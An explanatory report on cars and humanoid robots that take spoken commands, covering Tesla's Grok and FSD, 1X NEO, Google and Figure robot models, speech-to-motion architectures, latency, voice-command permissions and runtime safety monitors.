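# Cars and robots that converse, explain themselves and remember their users: safety and oversight

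## What is being joined, and how far it has gone

Conversational cars and robots are machines that people can address in ordinary speech and that also drive, walk or handle objects under software control. For a long time, a car's voice system could dial a number or play a song but had no link to the software that kept the car in its lane, and factory robots did not talk at all. Since 2025 several makers have built chat assistants like ChatGPT into cars and household robots, and some of them now want a spoken sentence to change what the machine physically does. Some observers expect a single system that does everything. Judging the safety of such a machine requires knowing which of these abilities a buyer can use today, which ones a company has promised, and which ones are only expected.

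### The parts

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers, trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given some words, it computes a probability for each possible next fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Many current models also accept pictures, and engineers call these vision-language models.

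An assistant is the part of the machine that converses with people. It consists of a language model, a microphone, a voice, standing instructions from the maker, and usually a list of functions the model can call, such as setting a destination or changing the cabin temperature. The list matters for safety because an assistant with no functions to call can talk but cannot operate the machine.

A controller turns sensor data into steering, braking or joint movement many times a second. Engineers may write its rules by hand or train a neural network on recordings of driving or robot movement. Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a trained controller that turns camera images into driving commands without needing words as an intermediate step.

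A vision-language-action model is a single neural network that takes in images and words and produces movements, and sometimes words. Developers often start with a vision-language model and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Given a camera image and a request to put a cup in the sink, the trained model controls the robot's arm by producing a series of positions for it, where an ordinary language model would produce a sentence.

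Personality here means a consistent way of speaking, and in some products of moving, that the maker sets or the user chooses. It does not imply an inner life. Persistent memory is information about people, places and past events that the machine keeps and uses in later sessions, for instance where a driver likes to park. Oversight is people's ability to know what the machine is doing, stop it, correct it and hold someone accountable. An owner with a stop button but no record of what happened has only partial oversight.

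### The prospect

The prospect is a single system that talks with people, controls the car or robot's movements, explains those movements, and keeps information about its user from one day to the next.

The clearest recent statement of this idea came on 9 September 2026 from Whole Mars Catalog, an X account that follows Tesla closely. It predicted that one general intelligence would some day do the work of both FSD and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. This was an outsider's forecast, not a company announcement, and it didn't say when the change would happen. Basenor's *Grok and FSD Merging One Day* (2026), from a Tesla accessory shop's newsroom, reproduced the post and advised owners to treat it as informed speculation.

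Whole Mars Catalog regards the present arrangement as transitional. The FSD network runs on chips inside the car, while Grok runs mostly on remote servers that the car reaches over a data connection. The account conceded that today's in-car chips and models are too weak to run one general intelligence on board. That limitation has become more important since September. On 22 November Musk wrote that Tesla's next computer, AI5, would go into the company's humanoid robot, Optimus, and that cars would stay with the current AI4, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026). If Tesla keeps to that plan, a merged system in a car would have to run on a chip that Whole Mars Catalog considers too weak, or depend on a data connection for split-second driving decisions. Smaller and better models could change this, but for now a merger looks more likely in a robot than in a car.

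Tesla and xAI share some engineering. Clubic's *Grok s'apprête à prendre davantage de place dans les Tesla* reported that Yun-Ta Tsai, a senior Tesla engineer, confirmed in May 2026 that the company uses Grok Build extensively to develop FSD and the Cybercab, its two-seat robotaxi. But using a language model to help develop a controller does not put the model into the controller. The assistant and the controller also belong to different companies. SpaceX has run Grok since it acquired xAI in February 2026, and directors of Tesla and SpaceX were still negotiating a merger in about early December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026).

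An assistant can be connected to a controller or merged with it. In a connected system, the assistant passes requests to the controller, and the two remain separate programs. In a merged system, one network would both process the request and steer. The September forecast is about merger, whereas Tesla's products and promises so far are about connection. The distinction matters because an engineer can log, check or block a request that travels between two programs, while a merged network may offer no point at which to do this.

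### Grok in Tesla cars

Tesla put Grok into its cars in July 2025, at first only for conversation. Singh (2026) writes in *Tesla FSD & Grok AI* that Tesla's 2025 Holiday Update let drivers ask Grok to find a destination, add a stop or change the route. In June 2026, Clubic reported that Grok handled navigation while FSD ran on its own algorithms. Even with this separation, a spoken request can indirectly affect where the car goes, because a car that is driving itself will change course if its destination changes.

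An update in spring 2026 let drivers start a conversation by saying "Hey Grok", without pressing a button. In July, Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Slips* (2026) still described Grok as unable to operate any car controls except navigation. Tesla began distributing its Summer Update on 21 July. According to Basenor, the update extended Grok's voice controls to phone calls, music, climate and the glovebox.

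Spoken driving commands would tell the controller how to drive as well as where to go. Musk promised something similar in February 2026, and *This is when Tesla's FSD gets voice controls through Grok* (Vlad, 2026) reported a firmer promise on 19 June. A Tesla owner had asked to talk to Grok the way one talks to an Uber driver. The owner's three examples were "turn right here", "drop us off right here" because of the traffic, and dropping passengers at the entrance before parking far away. Musk replied that this would be ready "in about 3 months or so". *Direct your Tesla using your voice like your personal driver* (techAU, 2026) put that at late September and added that Musk's forecasts tend to slip. In July another owner suggested directing the car to a particular house by describing it, as in "the white house on the left". Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI software, answered that his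 team was working on it but gave no date.

By the first days of December, Tesla had still not released spoken driving commands, which Musk had estimated would arrive by September. On 21 November it began to release version 15 of FSD to a first group of owners, with a wide release due in December as part of the 2026 Holiday Update. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) printed the full release notes, which list no spoken driving commands. Musk did not mention any among the changes he confirmed for the wide release either. The Holiday Update is the next release that could include them.

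Version 15 does bring the car closer to explaining itself and remembering its user, though without Grok. Its new display, Reality View, shows a generated video of the car's surroundings as if filmed from above the roof. Tesla says the network that drives the car also produces this video. Arrows mark FSD's planned turns and pins mark where it plans to park, which gives the driver a kind of running visual explanation. The software also uses the owner's parking history to pick a space, a modest form of persistent memory.

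Control through the display was crude at first. In *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, Nedelea describes a drive of about 25 minutes by Sawyer Merritt, who could see which parking space the car had chosen but could not change it by tapping another. He had to switch to manual, select the space and engage FSD again before the car parked where he wanted. Musk has since promised an update that will let drivers send the car to a spot by pointing at it on the screen, so Tesla may well offer this before it lets drivers direct the car by voice.

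Spoken driving commands could eventually be available to many people. Tesla counted 1.74 million paying FSD customers in the third quarter of 2026, up from 1.04 million a year earlier, Teslarati reported. The count includes outright purchases and monthly subscriptions but not free trials. Some of these customers own cars with the older Hardware 3 computer, which run a reduced version of FSD, and Tesla has not told them whether they will get version 15.

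All of them must still watch the road at all times. Tesla claims that version 15 handles safety-critical cases 25 times better, but it has neither defined a critical case nor given the baseline. Its October safety report counts 6.0 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged and 660,000 for the average American driver, a ratio of about nine. The ratio falls to about three when the comparison is with similar cars, since Teslas driven manually with active safety features on travel 2.0 million miles per major collision. Nobody outside the company has audited these numbers, according to *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*. Tesla's dates also call for caution. In April Musk expected customers to have unsupervised driving "probably" in the last quarter of 2026; by October Elluswamy was speaking of the first customer cars joining the company's robotaxi fleet around the second quarter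 of 2027.

### Robots for the home and the shop floor

Among products on sale, NEO, a humanoid robot from 1X, comes close to the full combination on paper. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the company's launch announcement of 28 October 2025, describes a built-in language model for conversation, the ability to recognise when someone is addressing the robot, and a memory that carries context between conversations. Owners can assign chores by voice or button, or schedule them for later. According to the announcement, from the first day NEO will open doors for guests, fetch objects and turn off the lights at night. Its listed chores also include folding laundry, tidying and organising shelves, and an owner can book a 1X employee to guide it remotely through a task it has not learned. Early access costs $20,000, with delivery in the United States in 2026. 1X plans to add a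 subscription at $499 a month later and to expand to other countries from 2027.

The robot has performed well below that description. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that in one of the first trials by journalists, it took more than a minute to bring a bottle of water from the refrigerator and two minutes to fold one garment, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled every movement. 1X has since presented a model that first generates a short video of the task and then converts the video into motion, which takes about twelve seconds of computing for five seconds of movement. The company expects to need fewer human guides over time, but only use in the first households can show whether it will. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, similarly judged in July that the robot's hands are impressive but that it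 still lacks reliable autonomy.

1X appears not to have delivered its NEO robot to customers by the end of November 2026. In April 1X (2026) announced full-scale production at a factory in Hayward, California, with capacity for 10,000 robots a year. The first robots were going to the company's laboratory and to internal home testing, and employees were the first to take them home. 1X also reported that it had sold out its first year's production in five days, but SMARTmania explains that these sales were reservations with a refundable $200 deposit. On 3 November Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming". At the end of that month Dagens PS's *Robotmiljonären köper lyxstuga för 89 miljoner* (2026), an article mainly about the founder's new holiday property, found no confirmation that customers had received any. This evidence is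 weak because a few deliveries could have gone unnoticed, but 1X has every reason to publicise the first one.

Koetsier reports that 1X employees have been using rejected NEO heads, without bodies, as voice-operated controls for their homes. In a company video, someone asks one of these heads to pick a film, and the television starts *The Lord of the Rings*. The conversational part of the product is already useful without the part that moves.

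Google supplies models to robot builders, and its current range keeps conversation and movement in separate networks. The range, released on 30 July (Google DeepMind, 2026), includes Gemini Robotics ER 2, a vision-language model that talks with people and plans tasks lasting several minutes. It then passes the movements to a vision-language-action model, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. Any developer can use the planning model, but only early-access partners can use the movement models.

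General models with no special training for robots may bring a merged system closer. In *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence*, Graesser and Xia (2025) showed developers in June 2025 how Google's ordinary Gemini models could identify objects in a robot's camera picture and handle complex questions about a scene. By 18 November 2026, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, had described the "astonishing ability" of general-purpose models to run robots, linking to a post on Google's developers' blog about Gemini Hydrogen for robotics. According to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, Astra, a language model that OpenAI did not design for the physical world, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm and a video feed.

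A robot that has painted a bridge once is still far from dependable. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. They also quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who now expects robots in daily life within five to ten years. Three years ago he would have said probably not in his lifetime.

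Chinese carmakers are building humanoids too. XPeng presented the finished version of its robot IRON in Guangzhou on 25 November 2026 and plans mass production from January 2027, according to *XPENG IRON Humanoid Robot Heads to Mass Production in January* (Holden, 2026). The company says IRON runs its AI model on board and has no remote operator, which would set it apart from NEO. IRON will first work in XPeng's own stores, where the company chooses the surroundings and outsiders will have little chance to test that claim.

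In the first days of December 2026 the position was as follows.

| | Shipped | Announced | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla cars | Grok for conversation and navigation, and for cabin controls according to Basenor; FSD version 15 for a first group of owners, who must watch the road | Spoken driving commands, promised for about September 2026; version 15 for owners generally in December; pointing at a spot on the screen | Grok and FSD as one intelligence, expected by Whole Mars Catalog without a date |
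| 1X NEO | No confirmed delivery to a customer; robots in employees' homes, according to SMARTmania | First American customers in 2026, other countries from 2027 | A shrinking need for human guides, expected by 1X |
| Google's robot models | Gemini Robotics ER 2 for developers; movement models for early-access partners | No dated promise of wider access to the movement models | Robots in daily life within five to ten years, expected by Jie Tan |
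| XPeng IRON | Nothing yet | Mass production from January 2027, first in XPeng's own stores | None stated |

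## How to tell how speech and motion are connected

Makers connect speech to motion in at least four ways, from two programs that exchange an address to one network that produces both words and movements. The choice determines what an outsider can inspect. It also affects how quickly a spoken correction can change a movement, and whether an update to the conversation software can change how the machine drives or handles objects.

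### Four designs

In the simplest arrangement, the assistant is separate from the controller that drives the car. When a passenger says "take me to the station", the assistant's language model calls the navigation function with the station's address. The navigation program works out a route, and the controller follows it, computing steering and braking from its own sensors. Only the address passes between the assistant and the driving system, as with Grok and FSD today. If Grok's server stopped responding, the driver would lose the conversation, but the car should still be able to drive.

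A language model can instead plan a task and call fixed skills from a list the developer provides. If a user asks for a cup to be put in the sink, the model writes a sequence of calls: go to the table, grasp the cup, go to the sink, release. Separate programs carry out each call and return a result before the model issues the next one. Google demonstrated this with Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Gemini Robotics ER 2 called Spot's existing functions for navigation and arm movement, and the robot fetched a packet of popcorn.

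A call can include more than the name of a skill. In *Endowing GPT-4 with a Humanoid Body* (Jian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a general-purpose model specified a location and a short description of a motion, from which a second model generated the joint movements. The humanoid completed 90.2% of its interaction tasks. A robot limited to a fixed list of skills is less useful, but a tester can try every skill in advance.

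In a third design, a slow reasoning model steers a fast movement model, and both run continuously. Several times a second, the slow model uses the camera image and the request to produce a summary of what the robot should be doing. The fast model computes the next joint positions from the latest summary and fresh sensor data. In *Helix*, the American company Figure's system for its humanoid robots, the summary is a latent vector, a list of numbers that the two models learned to use during training and that people cannot read.

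In Google's version, described in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the reasoning model sends instructions to the movement model as sentences. When asked to pack a suitcase for London, the reasoning model looks up the itinerary and the weather forecast, then sends an instruction to pack the rain jacket. The movement model divides this into segments of a few seconds, such as picking the jacket out of the wardrobe. It can also write out smaller steps, such as moving the gripper to the left, before carrying them out. An assessor can read the instructions, but the robot's movements may not match them. Wulff, Tavella and colleagues point out in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) that developers usually train the two outputs separately and score only whether the task succeeded.

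In the most closely merged design, one network produces both words and movements. It processes the image and the request together, in the same layers, and outputs either a sentence or a movement command. Google DeepMind's RT-2 worked this way in 2023. Among driving systems, NVIDIA's Alpamayo comes close, since it both writes a reasoning trace and plans a path.

A maker's label is not enough to tell which design a machine uses. Figure advertises Helix as "one neural network", meaning that the same trained parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) serve every task. But the same announcement describes two models running on separate chips, one with 7 billion parameters and the other with 80 million.

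### How a movement becomes model output

A language model writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To make one move a robot, developers had to express movements in that vocabulary. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes each movement command with eight values: the change in the hand's position along three directions, its rotation about three axes, the opening of the gripper, and a signal that the task is over. It divides the range of each value except the last into 256 equal, numbered bins. If the hand could move up to 10 centimetres either way in one step, each position bin would cover a little under a millimetre.

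A command then became a short string of numbers. The network learned to write this string when asked what the robot should do next, just as it would write a sentence when asked about a picture. During a robot task, the software allowed only movement tokens, so every command was well formed but not necessarily sensible. For ordinary questions, the network could use its full vocabulary.

The method was slow because the network had to do a full round of computation for every token. The largest RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, too many for a computer on the robot, so it ran in Google's cloud and produced one to three commands a second. A version with 5 billion parameters produced about five a second. Later developers compressed the strings, but writing out one second of movement still took about 750 milliseconds, according to Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) in *Knowledge Insulating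 Vision-Language-Action Models*.

Many newer models produce movements as continuous values instead of tokens. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) attached a small network, called an action expert, to a vision-language model. The action expert learns by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into a usable movement in small steps. Their company, Physical Intelligence, has since extended this family of models, most recently with *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026).

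Training starts from a recorded movement *A*, which in π0 is a chunk of 50 successive commands, and random noise *ε* of the same size. The software mixes them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

*x* = τ*A* + (1 − τ)*ε*

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded movement. The network receives the mixture together with the camera images, the request and the robot's joint angles, and it learns to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the movement, *A* − *ε*. (Black and colleagues print this difference with the opposite sign, but their procedure for generating movements works only with this one.)

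To produce a new movement, the system draws fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in ten steps, each covering a tenth of the way. If the right value for one joint is 0.3 and the noise is −0.5, the direction is 0.8, so each step adds 0.08 and the tenth reaches 0.3. In use, the network has no recording to aim at, so it relies on what it learned from thousands of hours of recordings. Different noise can lead to different movements that are equally good. This matters when a robot can reach round an obstacle on either side, since the average of the two paths would hit it.

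This method is much faster than writing tokens because it produces all 50 commands together, and only the small action expert repeats the ten steps. Black and colleagues report control at up to 50 hertz, or 50 times a second. Driess and colleagues give 10 hertz for the same model, against 1.3 for models that write movements token by token. The first paper is probably counting commands sent to the motors, and the second new computations. Between computations, the robot carries out commands based on an older camera image.

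### Sizes and rates

The developers' own papers and announcements give these figures.

| Model | Language and images | Movement | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 (2023) | One network of 55 billion parameters | Same network, 1 to 3 commands a second | Nothing separate |
| π0 | 3 billion parameters | 300 million; up to 50 commands a second | Internal features |
| Helix | 7 billion; 7 to 9 updates a second | 80 million; 200 commands a second | One latent vector |
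| Helix 02 | No size given | 200 joint targets a second, then a balance network of 10 million at 1,000 a second | Latent vectors, then joint targets |
| GR00T N1 | 1.34 billion; 10 updates a second | About 0.9 billion; 120 commands a second | Features from a middle layer |
| Gemini Robotics 2 | No size or rate given | No size or rate given | Calls to the movement model |

Helix's fast model issues 22 to 29 commands for every update from the slow one. A spoken correction can therefore reach the arms only with the slow model's next update, which takes at least a ninth to a seventh of a second after the machine has recognised the speech. Figure trained the fast model with this lag so that it would learn to work with slightly old summaries.

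Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the successor, which adds a network for balance beneath the other two. This network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Engineers can review code line by line, but they can judge a trained network mainly by testing it, so this layer probably became harder to assess, even if it now works better.

*GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA's open model for humanoid robots, computes 16 commands in 63.9 milliseconds. The robot takes 133 milliseconds to carry them out, at 120 commands a second, so the computation stays ahead of the robot. The movement module takes its input from the twelfth layer of the language model, because NVIDIA found that this was faster and worked better than using the final layer, which produces the words. If such a robot also spoke, its sentences would not show what the movement module had received. According to NVIDIA, a later version,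 N1.7, still uses flow matching and follows the same general architecture.

*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces the successor to Gemini Robotics 1.5 but does not give model sizes or control rates. The range includes a movement model that runs on the robot itself. This model is based on Google's smaller Gemma models, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026). A buyer who needs to know how quickly a robot using these models reacts will have to ask or measure it.

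### What a delay costs

If a spoken request goes to a remote server and the reply takes two seconds, a car at 70 miles an hour travels about 63 metres before it can act on the answer. At 30 miles an hour it travels about 27 metres, which is enough to miss the turning when a passenger says "turn right here". A server with that delay can set a destination, but it is too slow to help in an emergency.

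Running the language model in the car removes the network delay, but the speed at which the chip reads memory still limits how fast the model can write. To write one token, the chip normally has to read all of the model's parameters from memory. For example, if the model occupies 8 gigabytes and the chip reads 300 gigabytes a second, the model can write at most about 37 tokens a second. At that rate, a 40-token explanation, roughly 30 words, takes just over a second, during which a car at 70 miles an hour travels 33 metres. Processing the request and the camera images beforehand takes additional time.

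Adding memory does not remove the bandwidth limit. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Unsupervised FSD future likely to bring Starlink to every model* reported that Elon Musk gave this as one reason for fitting Tesla's next car computer, AI4.5, with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, because the larger amount would be hard to use at the memory's bandwidth. At the illustrative speed above, a model that filled 24 gigabytes would generate at most 12 or 13 tokens a second. Developers can raise the rate by compressing the parameters or by using models that need only some of their parameters for each token.

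A machine must either delay each movement while it writes an explanation or move first and explain afterwards. Google addresses this by letting Gemini Robotics ER 2 work out the next step while the current movement continues. This suits household tasks better than sudden events. In Google's tests of finding the moment when something happens in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, the model was off by 0.96 seconds on average, which is long enough for a cup to overflow. Quick reactions have to come from the fast movement model, the controller or a separate safety monitor.

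### Why training on movement can damage conversation

Training adjusts a network's parameters to improve its output on the training examples. Robot recordings contain movements to reproduce but very little conversation, so training on them can overwrite what the model needs for conversation.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ChatVLA*, compared three sets of training data to measure how robot training damages a model's ability to converse and understand pictures. Trained on robot recordings alone, the model scored zero on all six tests of these abilities and produced only babble when asked a question. Adding written reasoning steps to the recordings restored some of this ability and also improved the model's control of the robot. Adding ordinary pairs of pictures and text instead preserved conversation best, but the robot's success rate on real tasks fell sharply.

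The researchers concluded that the old knowledge was still partly there, since even formulaic reasoning text brought some of it back. They also concluded that talking and moving compete for the same parameters. They therefore trained ChatVLA on movement first and added pictures and text afterwards. The model has separate processing layers for conversation and control, but both use the same attention layers, which relate the parts of the input to one another.

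This recovered most of the loss. ChatVLA scored 37.4 on MMMU, a test of university-level questions about images. The vision-language model it started from scored 41.1, and OpenVLA, a widely used robot model, scored zero. On questions about charts, ChatVLA scored 59.9, compared with 73.5 for the original model. It also outperformed OpenVLA on 25 real robot tasks. Because of the separate layers, ChatVLA talks and moves with partly different parameters, although its developers present it as a single network.

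A robot that stops following instructions is a hazard, which makes this a more serious fault than poor conversation. In one of Driess and colleagues' examples, π0 was supposed to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of rubbish instead. They suspect that the newly attached action expert causes such failures, because its parameters start out random and its early training signals disturb the language model. Freezing the language model's parameters did not help. The robot then failed every trial, because the language model had never learned from robot data.

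Their remedy, knowledge insulation, trains the two parts at the same time. The language model learns movements as tokens, the action expert learns them as continuous values, and the software blocks the expert's training signal from reaching the language model. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026) reports that π0.6, trained this way, kept its ability to follow instructions. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, recommends the technique for adding an action expert to an existing model.

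Later results are mixed. *Actions as Language* (2025) found that π0.5 scored poorly on most tests of answering questions about pictures, although its developers had included such material in its training. The models in that comparison differ in size, which weakens the finding. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a model can also learn to ignore instructions and act on the picture alone if each scene in its training data implies the task. The LangForce training method makes the model depend on the instructions and preserves ordinary text conversation, but conversation about images may still deteriorate. Fluent small talk is therefore poor evidence that a robot can describe what is in front of it. A tester should ask the robot what its camera shows and give it instructions that the scene does not suggest.

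### What Tesla shares and what Waymo keeps apart

According to release notes published by Teslarati, Tesla's version 15 has a vision encoder that is shared between FSD, Robotaxi and Optimus and was trained on millions of internet videos. A vision encoder is the first stage of the network and converts camera images into numbers for the later stages to use. Because the encoder is shared, both cars and humanoid robots can use what the network learns about people, objects and surfaces.

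The shared encoder does not merge the later stages, which turn those numbers into steering for cars or arm movements for robots. It does not involve conversation either, since the notes mention neither Grok nor speech. It is also unclear from the notes whether cars and robots run identical copies of the encoder or versions adjusted for each. Teslarati quotes Musk as describing the model in the car as a "conditional mean-flow model" that works from the encoder's recent output. Mean flow is related to flow matching but needs fewer steps, and his description does not mention language.

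If cars, robotaxis and robots share an encoder that tends to miss a certain kind of object, they may all miss it. An assessor who learns of a perception fault in one product should ask about the others and expect Tesla to retest them all after changing the encoder.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, chose to keep conversation separate from driving. Press reports in December 2025 described a Gemini-based ride assistant instructed to keep itself distinct from the software that drives the car and not to comment on the driving. Google now offers developers a Gemini model that directs robots, so the separation looks like a choice rather than a technical limit.

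The rule prevents the assistant from inventing a reason for a sudden stop, but it also leaves a worried passenger without an answer from the assistant. A language model can fail to follow its written instructions, and Waymo can rewrite them and may have done so since December. An assistant with no function for steering or braking gives firmer protection. An assessor should ask Waymo for the assistant's current function list as well as its current instructions.

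### One network or several

The best argument for a single network is that knowledge learned from language can also guide motion. Brohan and colleagues objected that in earlier planners, the programs moving the robot did not benefit from the language model's knowledge. RT-2, by contrast, could choose a rock to use as a hammer or an energy drink for a tired person, although its robot recordings contained no such requests. Supporters expect the same kind of knowledge to help a car in rare scenes that its driving data does not cover.

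RT-2's results support only part of that expectation. It applied familiar movements to unfamiliar requests, but it learned no physical skills beyond those in its recordings. A car with similar training might recognise an overturned lorry but have little practice in driving round it. A slow model and a fast one can also share knowledge. A robot running Helix, which pairs the two, picked up a toy cactus when asked for "the desert item".

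Figure has another argument for integration. Robots with separate controllers for walking and handling objects must stop, steady themselves and then reach, and the company calls these handovers between controllers slow and brittle. This supports combining the controllers for movement, but it has little bearing on whether speech should be combined with them.

Separation lets engineers test each part alone. Google, for instance, has tested its planning model with a real movement model, with a simulated one and with a person operating the robot remotely. If the planner fails with a skilled human operator, the fault is probably in the planning. Separation can also stop a fault in one part from spreading to another. If an assistant can only send addresses to a car, a bad update to the assistant may take the car to the wrong town, but it does not change how the car brakes.

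These benefits depend on the parts actually being independent. Figure says it can improve Helix's two models separately, but it trained them together and used the fast model's errors to adjust the slow one. After a change to either model, an assessor should therefore ask for a test of both together. Separate parts can also fail when one passes instructions to the other, for instance when the plan is correct but the movement model misreads the instruction.

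The case for separate models is stronger for a machine being assessed today. A slow model and a fast one already provide much of the shared knowledge, and a readable message between them gives an assessor something to inspect. A single network would have to handle rare scenes clearly better to justify losing that message. *Vision-Language-Action Models* advises developers to start with a single network, but to choose a hierarchy when they need readable subtasks or corrections from users during a task. A car or household robot under human oversight needs both, so this advice favors a hierarchy for such machines.

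### Questions for the maker

- What exactly reaches the moving part when someone speaks? Ask for a log of one request. An address or the name of a skill means that the maker can check requests before the machine acts. A sentence is readable, but the maker still has to show that the movements match it. If only a latent vector passes, or nothing separate at all, the assessor will have to rely on tests of behaviour.

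- Can the machine keep moving safely with the assistant switched off and the data connection cut? If it can, the controller does not depend on the assistant from moment to moment. If it cannot, a failure of the conversation software or the network is also a failure of motion, and the maker should demonstrate what the machine does then.

- Which parameters change when the company updates the assistant? If the controller has its own and they stay the same, earlier driving or handling tests still count, and only the requests passing between the two need new ones. If the update changes shared parameters, the maker should repeat the movement tests.

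- How often does the machine compute a fresh movement from new sensor data, and how long does a spoken correction take to change it? The rate of commands to the motors does not answer this, because many commands can come from one computation. A long delay means that people cannot rely on speech to stop the machine and need a button or pedal.

- How did the company test instruction following after training the model on movement? Good evidence includes requests that go against what the scene suggests, such as leaving a dirty plate where it is. A maker with only overall success rates cannot show whether the machine responds to the words or merely does what is usual in that scene.

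## Limiting what a spoken request can make the machine do

A passenger in a self-driving car says "turn right here" while a cyclist rides alongside. Before the car turns, its software has to recognise the words, decide whether the speaker may give orders, work out where "here" is, check that the turn is safe, and perhaps ask the passenger to confirm. A mistake at any step can send the car the wrong way or into the cyclist. Because each step can fail in its own way, an assessor should follow a single request through all of them.

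### Who is speaking and who may command

"Turn right here" can be hard to recognise because "right" can be a direction or just emphasis. The Tesla owner whose wishes Vlad reported also wanted to say "drop us off right here". If loud music drowns out "drop us off", the software picks up only "right here", and a language model may misinterpret that as a request to turn. Recognition software usually attaches a confidence score to its text, and the maker chooses the score below which the assistant asks the passenger to repeat the request. The car does things nobody asked for if this threshold is too low, but if it is too high, the assistant asks for so many repeats that people stop using it.

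The microphone also picks up children and the radio. A wake phrase such as "Hey Grok" filters out most ordinary conversation, but a child or an actor in an advertisement can say it too. Several microphones together can locate the seat a voice comes from. The car can also subtract the sound of its own loudspeakers, but not that of a video on a passenger's phone. A stored voiceprint can help tell a parent from a child, but the maker then has to keep biometric data, and the car may reject its owner's voice when he has a cold. A button on the steering wheel gives the clearest sign that the driver meant to speak to the car, but it excludes anyone who cannot press it.

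A car that knows who spoke must still decide whether to obey. A car running FSD has a driver who must supervise it, so the driver's instructions should override a passenger's. A robotaxi has no driver, so the person who booked the ride is the natural choice to be in charge. If one passenger says "turn right here" and another says "no, straight on", a car that obeys the latest voice will switch its indicator on and off and may change course halfway into the junction. Keeping to the current route until the person in charge decides is safer, because a nearby cyclist can predict what the car will do.

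One workable policy for a car lets anyone ask it to slow down, but restricts who can send it somewhere new.

| Request | Who may make it | What the car does first |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down or stop | Anyone on board, including a child | Looks for a safe place to pull over, without braking sharply in fast traffic |
| Turn, change the route or drop someone off | The driver, or whoever booked the ride | Shows the chosen place and lets people cancel |
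| Open a door | The same people | Waits until the car is stationary and no cyclist is approaching |
| Break the speed limit or switch off the safety monitor | Nobody, by voice | Refuses and explains why |

Household robots need finer rules, because a guest may reasonably ask for a glass of water but not for the contents of a desk drawer. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in use, points out that testing a model does not establish what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site. The owner or operator has to decide that, and the maker has to provide a way to enter the decision.

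### Where "here" is

A passenger who says "here" means a place near the car at the moment of speaking. If the assistant needs 1.5 seconds to process the sentence, a car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels 21 metres in that time, and may be past one driveway and level with the next. The software should therefore record when each word was spoken and match it to the camera image and position from that moment. An assistant that uses the latest image instead will tend to choose a driveway too far along, and testers can check for this error, which grows with speed.

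Even with correct timing, a spoken request may match several places. The software can score each one using the map, the cameras and the planned destination. If one driveway scores far above the others, the car can prepare to turn. If two have similar scores, the maker has to choose whether the car asks immediately, which takes time, or drives on until it can stop and ask. Guessing may put the car in a neighbour's drive, which is mostly embarrassing, or in the exit lane of a car park, which is dangerous.

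### What a safety monitor checks

Once the software has identified where to turn, the controller checks that the car can turn there safely, as part of ordinary driving. A separate, simpler system called a safety monitor makes its own check and can override the controller when the car is about to exceed a fixed physical limit.

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s so that engineers could use advanced control software without having to prove it correct. Simplex has two controllers and a switch. The advanced controller performs better but its behaviour can't be guaranteed, so engineers back it up with a simple one that they can prove will bring the machine to safety from a known range of situations. The switch checks many times a second whether the advanced controller's next command would take the machine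 outside that range. If so, the simple controller takes over while it can still bring the machine to safety.

For a car whose simple controller just brakes in a straight line, that range depends on the stopping distance:

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act and *a* the rate at which they slow the car. The first term is the distance covered during the delay, and the second is the distance covered while braking. At 13.9 metres a second (50 kilometres an hour), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car travels 6.95 metres before it starts to slow and 16.1 metres after that, about 23 metres in all. The monitor must act when a stationary obstacle is at least 23 metres ahead, plus a margin for sensor error. If it waits until 20 metres, the car will hit the obstacle at about 22 kilometres an hour. If a wet road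 halves the braking rate, the car needs 39 metres, so a monitor set for dry tarmac will act too late.

Later work, under the broader name of runtime assurance, often changes a command slightly instead of handing control to a second system. The monitor can turn the clear distance ahead, *g*, into a maximum speed by solving the same equation for *v*:

*v*max = −*at* + √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ag*)

With 15 metres of clear road and the same delay and brakes, the limit is 10.7 metres a second, about 39 kilometres an hour. The monitor can reduce the speed without changing the steering, which passengers will find less alarming than a full stop. Aircraft use related methods, such as the automatic ground-collision system on the American F-16 fighter, which keeps predicting a recovery manoeuvre and takes control only when the pilot is about to lose the last chance to perform one.

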